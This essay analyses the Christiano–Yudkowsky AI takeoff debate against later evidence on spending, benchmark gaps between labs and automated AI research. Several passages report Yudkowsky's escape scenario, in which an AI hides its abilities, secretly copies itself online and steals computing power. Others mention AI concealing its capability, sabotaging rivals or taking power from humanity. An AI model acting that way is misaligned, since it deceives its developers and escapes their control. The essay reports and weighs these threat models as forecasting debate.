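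His other examples were economic. He called a self-driving car that handles 99 percent of road situations "economically almost worthless". He also said that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little when getting permission to sell it takes years.

Christiano and Cotra answered that many industries do not face these barriers, including chip design, data centres, manufacturing and shipping. Cotra noted that Google was already using machine learning to decide how to share work among its AI chips. Their answer works well for the economy, especially since faster progress in chips and data centres also speeds up AI. It doesn't address the example of concealment, where the AI gains by appearing less capable than it is.

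Crossing a practical threshold first often gives a project only a brief advantage. Yudkowsky said that AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, was good enough to start replacing laboratory methods, while its predecessor was not. DeepMind showed its results in November 2020, and by the following July a university team had published a program that was nearly as accurate. An AI that can act in secret is different because it might use a brief lead to sabotage its rivals or take over their computers.

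### Whose lead would it be?

Yudkowsky thought of the winner of an AI race as an AI that has escaped its developers' control, rather than the company or country people usually picture. In his debate with Christiano, he said that the system with the decisive strategic advantage would be the one that had improved itself explosively and built molecular machines. He argued that the technology of six months earlier would not have got 95 percent of the way to those abilities.

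He sketched how this might happen inside a lab. An AI that has been helping with a dozen experiments produces a better version of itself, and the excited staff give it ten times as much computing power. It works out that it should hide its abilities, then secretly builds a copy elsewhere on the internet, which steals more computing power and keeps improving. He stressed that this was only one of many possible routes. In this scenario the AI is far ahead of everyone, including the company, even though the company might be only slightly ahead of its competitors.

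Close competition between labs is therefore no evidence against Yudkowsky's view. He expected it, and doubted that rivals would wait if a cautious leader needed much more than six months to find a way of preventing disaster. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he roughly estimated that two years after the leading group becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. A group that could control its AI would have to use that interval for what he calls a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI.

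A two-year lead is within the range that Shulman, one of Yudkowsky's critics, expected from the history of other industries. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about what an AI could do in that time. The title of Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes plain that he did not think it mattered which lab came first. The book calls for an international halt.

Christiano replied to the 2022 list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that powerful AI could well take power from humanity deliberately and permanently, that systems capable of it might arrive soon, and that there might be no clear alarm beforehand. But he denied that an AI crosses a crucial threshold when it becomes smart enough to improve itself. He expected AI to do research much as people do and to get better at it gradually. He thought that before any system could overpower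 humanity with molecular machines, other AIs would have transformed research or done serious harm by less exotic means. He also rejected the idea that safety depends on one pivotal act, because many well-behaved AIs could reduce the danger bit by bit. For example, they could help with safety research and take up opportunities that a hostile AI would need to grow.

Christiano's disagreement with Yudkowsky was always a matter of degree. In the comments on their November 2021 talks, he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance to the more extreme kind of world Yudkowsky imagined. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026) reported a conversation in which Christiano put the chance of a slow takeoff, by his own definition, at 40 percent. If the report is right, he now thinks a fast takeoff is more likely than not, though he may still not believe in thresholds. In 2021 he described a fast takeoff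 without one, in which AI speeds up its own development smoothly but has little effect on the physical economy until very late. Several labs could go through such a takeoff and stay close in capability.

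## How competition between frontier labs since 2021 has been read

In their September 2021 talks, Christiano and Yudkowsky each described developments that would favor the other's view. Some of those developments have since happened. Most of them concern money or the speed of progress, and only a few bear on whether rival labs stay close in capability.

### The signs named in 2021

On 21 September Christiano imagined Google spending $100 billion to train one model. He guessed that the whole effort to build transformative AI, including chips, data centres and research, would cost about $10 trillion. Yudkowsky replied that an AI project costing more than $50 billion would give an outside observer weak evidence for Christiano's view. He thought spending of $10 trillion might be 20 times as likely on Christiano's view as on his own. Someone who began with even odds and then saw that much spent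 would give Christiano's view a probability of about 95 percent.

On a generous count, companies have passed the lower mark. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market listing in November 2026 (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in February 2026 that it would spend $175 billion to $185 billion on capital projects that year. But these sums pay for many models and for running them for customers, so they overstate the cost of any one AI. The $10 trillion mark is still far off. So far, spending supports Christiano only in the weak sense that Yudkowsky allowed.

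Christiano did worse on Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train AI. He thought Nvidia was selling them at about ten times their cost and that rivals would erode this markup, since Google had caught up quickly with its own chips. He expected Nvidia's shares to fall behind those of other companies exposed to AI, and was willing to use the chipmaker TSMC as the comparison. Nvidia's gross margin was about 65 percent in the financial year ending January 2022, so its prices were about 2.9 times its direct costs. In the quarter ending January 2026, the margin was about 75 percent, which put prices at about four times direct costs. Between September 2021 and the end of 2025, Nvidia's shares rose about eightfold and TSMC's less than threefold.

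This failure bears on an earlier exchange in which Yudkowsky remarked that Nvidia's markup seemed out of place in Christiano's world, and Christiano answered that the lead had not been worth much because Nvidia had sold few chips outside gaming. The lead then became enormously valuable, which gave rivals a strong reason to challenge it, yet it lasted for years. Google now rents its chips to competitors, including Anthropic, so the lead may not last. A chip also takes years to design and depends on software that customers already use, whereas a lab can copy a good idea in months. Nvidia's lead is therefore evidence that money can fail to close a gap, but weaker evidence that it will fail to close one between AI labs.

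Christiano also expected annual income from Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant of 2021, to rise quickly to something under $10 million and then double each year. At that rate, $10 million in 2022 would have grown to $160 million in 2026. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release. The comparison is rough because the products differ, but Yudkowsky had said coding tools were where he would bet on a big jump in income.

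Christiano and Yudkowsky never agreed on a large wager about takeoff, but they did give odds that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. Christiano gave an 8 percent chance and Yudkowsky at least 16 percent. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for gold. Because Yudkowsky had thought this at least twice as likely, the result should double the odds that an observer gives his view relative to Christiano's. Christiano had also given a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither model did.

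The bet tested how suddenly AI would improve at mathematics, so its outcome would have been the same if one lab had won gold years before anyone else. In fact, two labs announced the same score within days of each other, which is what Christiano expects when many labs compete.

### How far apart the labs are

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, up from its October 2025 estimate of three months. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so the lag looks about twice as long when measured by OpenAI's releases. Because the estimate depends so much on the method,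 the increase from three months to four may not mean that the gap has widened.

Epoch found a longer lag between countries. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The lag was still within that range on 20 April 2026, when the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot both released models that scored slightly above GPT-5, more than eight months after OpenAI released it.

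The three leading American labs are closer together. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 on Epoch's index, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 146.7 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 144.7. By the end of April 2026, the scores were 158.2 for GPT-5.5, 156.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 156.2 for Claude Opus 4.7. The gap between first and third shrank from 5.3 points to 2.0. Each of the later scores has a margin of error of several points either way, so it is unclear from the index which of the three labs was ahead.

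Several models have looked like breakaways when they appeared. The table shows how long the first rival took to match each one.

| Apparent breakaway | First rival to match it | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI), March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic), March 2024 | about 12 months | published test results |
| o1-preview (OpenAI), September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | about 4 months | published test results |
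| o3 (OpenAI), April 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI), July 2025 | 12 weeks | Epoch's index |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI), August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google), November 2025 | 15 weeks | Epoch's index |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic), April 2026 | not established | unknown | no public comparison |

The time in the first row depends on what counts as a match. Google published results for Gemini Ultra in December 2023 that rivalled GPT-4's, and counting those would cut the time to nine months. Public scores don't give a time for the last row because outsiders could not freely compare Mythos Preview with other models. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability.

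Counting only first matches also leaves out the labs that did not keep up. DeepSeek matched o1 within about four months, but its V3.2 model of December 2025 scored slightly below o3, which OpenAI had released in April. Meta disappointed many developers with Llama 4 in 2025, then spent heavily on researchers and data centres. Its Muse Spark scored 155.1 in April 2026, about three points behind GPT-5.5. Christiano's argument from investment predicts recoveries like Meta's, but DeepSeek's slide shows that an early match does not guarantee a later one. Any claim that frontier labs are close is also subject to selection bias, because a lab that falls far enough behind stops counting as a frontier lab.

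### Why public scores mislead

An index can score only the models its makers can test, and labs use their best models internally before releasing them. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until the following April. Counting from the announcement, xAI needed more than six months to match it, rather than the 12 weeks counted from release. The version OpenAI first showed was not identical to the one it released, but the example suggests how much release dates can understate a lead. If a lab kept its best model for its own research, as it might once AI did most of that research, its actual lead could grow while its lead in released models shrank.

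Distillation distorts the scores in the other direction, because a lab can use it to match a rival's test results without being able to produce the next advance itself.

Models with equal scores may also differ in usefulness. The index combines many benchmarks, so a model that is better at one kind of task can tie with a model that is better at another. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored about 156, but one may not be able to replace the other in every job.

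### Has AI-driven research widened the gaps?

If AI speeds up AI research, a lab with slightly better models might improve them faster and pull away. There is good evidence that AI can do more of this work. PostTrainBench tests whether an AI agent can improve an open-weight model by training it further. Import AI (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9 percent in September 2025, and that the best system scored 23.2 percent when the benchmark appeared in March 2026. By August, a system called Locus, which runs on Claude Opus 5, had reached 44.7 percent. With more computing power, Locus trained models that did better overall than the official, human-tuned version of a small Qwen model.

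In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but are less sure how it affects the pace of AI capabilities. Part of the difficulty is that research still has to wait for the tasks AI can't do yet. If AI did half of a lab's research work instantly and people did the other half at the old pace, the lab would move only twice as fast. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more alarmed, and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about that summer.

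The gaps between public models have not visibly widened, and the three American labs drew closer on Epoch's index between August 2025 and April 2026. Perhaps the speed-up is still too small to separate the labs, or they all have AI good enough to benefit from it about equally. The separation may also have begun among models that outsiders cannot test.

Automated research is a problem for one of Christiano's other 2021 forecasts. He did not expect an automated researcher that could carry out the machine-learning experiments of 2020 without human input before world output had doubled within a four-year period. Locus comes close to that, although PostTrainBench covers only one kind of experiment. World output is still growing at about 3 percent a year. Christiano allowed that such systems might appear at the start of the four-year doubling, so his forecast could still prove correct, but only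 if growth soon rises far above any rate on record.

### Competing readings

The leading labs have stayed within about a year of one another, and usually much closer, which fits Christiano's argument from investment. They have done so even though the field has not yet spent the trillions of dollars on AI research that he had in mind.

Close competition between labs counts against Yudkowsky only if he expected something else. In November 2021 he described his story as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply". Christiano objected that if they agreed about the near future, Yudkowsky could not later say that events had proved him right. The same reasoning limits how much close competition supports Christiano. It is evidence against people who expected one lab to be far ahead by now, but much weaker evidence against someone who expects a sharp break later.

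Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, expects that break soon. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and come out able to do things that sceptics now rule out. On that view, the present gaps between labs describe only the period before the loop. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues, illustrates how little closeness might help. In it, a Chinese lab is only about two months behind the American leader at the decisive moment, and fear of losing that lead pushes the Americans to keep going with an AI that they have reason to distrust.

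In July 2026, Kokotajlo's group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, making labs more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries (Axios, *First look*, 2026). He does not rely on competition to keep power divided, which is consistent with his 2021 view that even a short lead might be decisive.

Another reading is that a takeoff beginning now would be fast by Christiano's own definition, though he is known for predicting a slow one. AI is advancing quickly while the world economy grows at its usual rate, so an explosion would come before weaker AI had transformed the economy. Cotra described a similar path in Planned Obsolescence as the fast view, in which physical technology hardly changes while AI improves itself. If Christiano now gives a slow takeoff only a 40 percent chance, as the commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reported, he may largely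 accept this reading.

But a small difference in growth can decide whether a takeoff counts as slow or fast. Suppose that world output grows by 3 percent a year for three years. If it then grows by 83 percent in the fourth year, it has doubled in four years, and the takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. If it grows by 100 percent in the fourth year, the takeoff is fast. Labs might be equally close in both cases, so the label would be little help in judging whether one of them could pull far ahead.

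### What a six-week delay changes

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5 to 7 percent of the delay.

Any such estimate depends heavily on what rivals do. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project defines pacing by when AI above a certain level of capability is developed anywhere in a given country or in the world. A delay at one lab changes that date only if the lab would have got there first, or if others depend on its work. If Anthropic were years ahead of everyone, a full six-week halt would postpone the date by about six weeks. If a rival were close behind and carried on, it would get there first and the date would move by less. However, Anthropic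 is continuing its smaller-scale research, so the delay may set it back by much less than six weeks. The low figure is therefore consistent with a close race, but it could also reflect this continuing research.

The effect could be larger if other labs slowed down too. OpenAI has also said it wants to pace development, as Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project doubts that a slowdown within the United States could last long enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the American lead over China is far shorter. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead.
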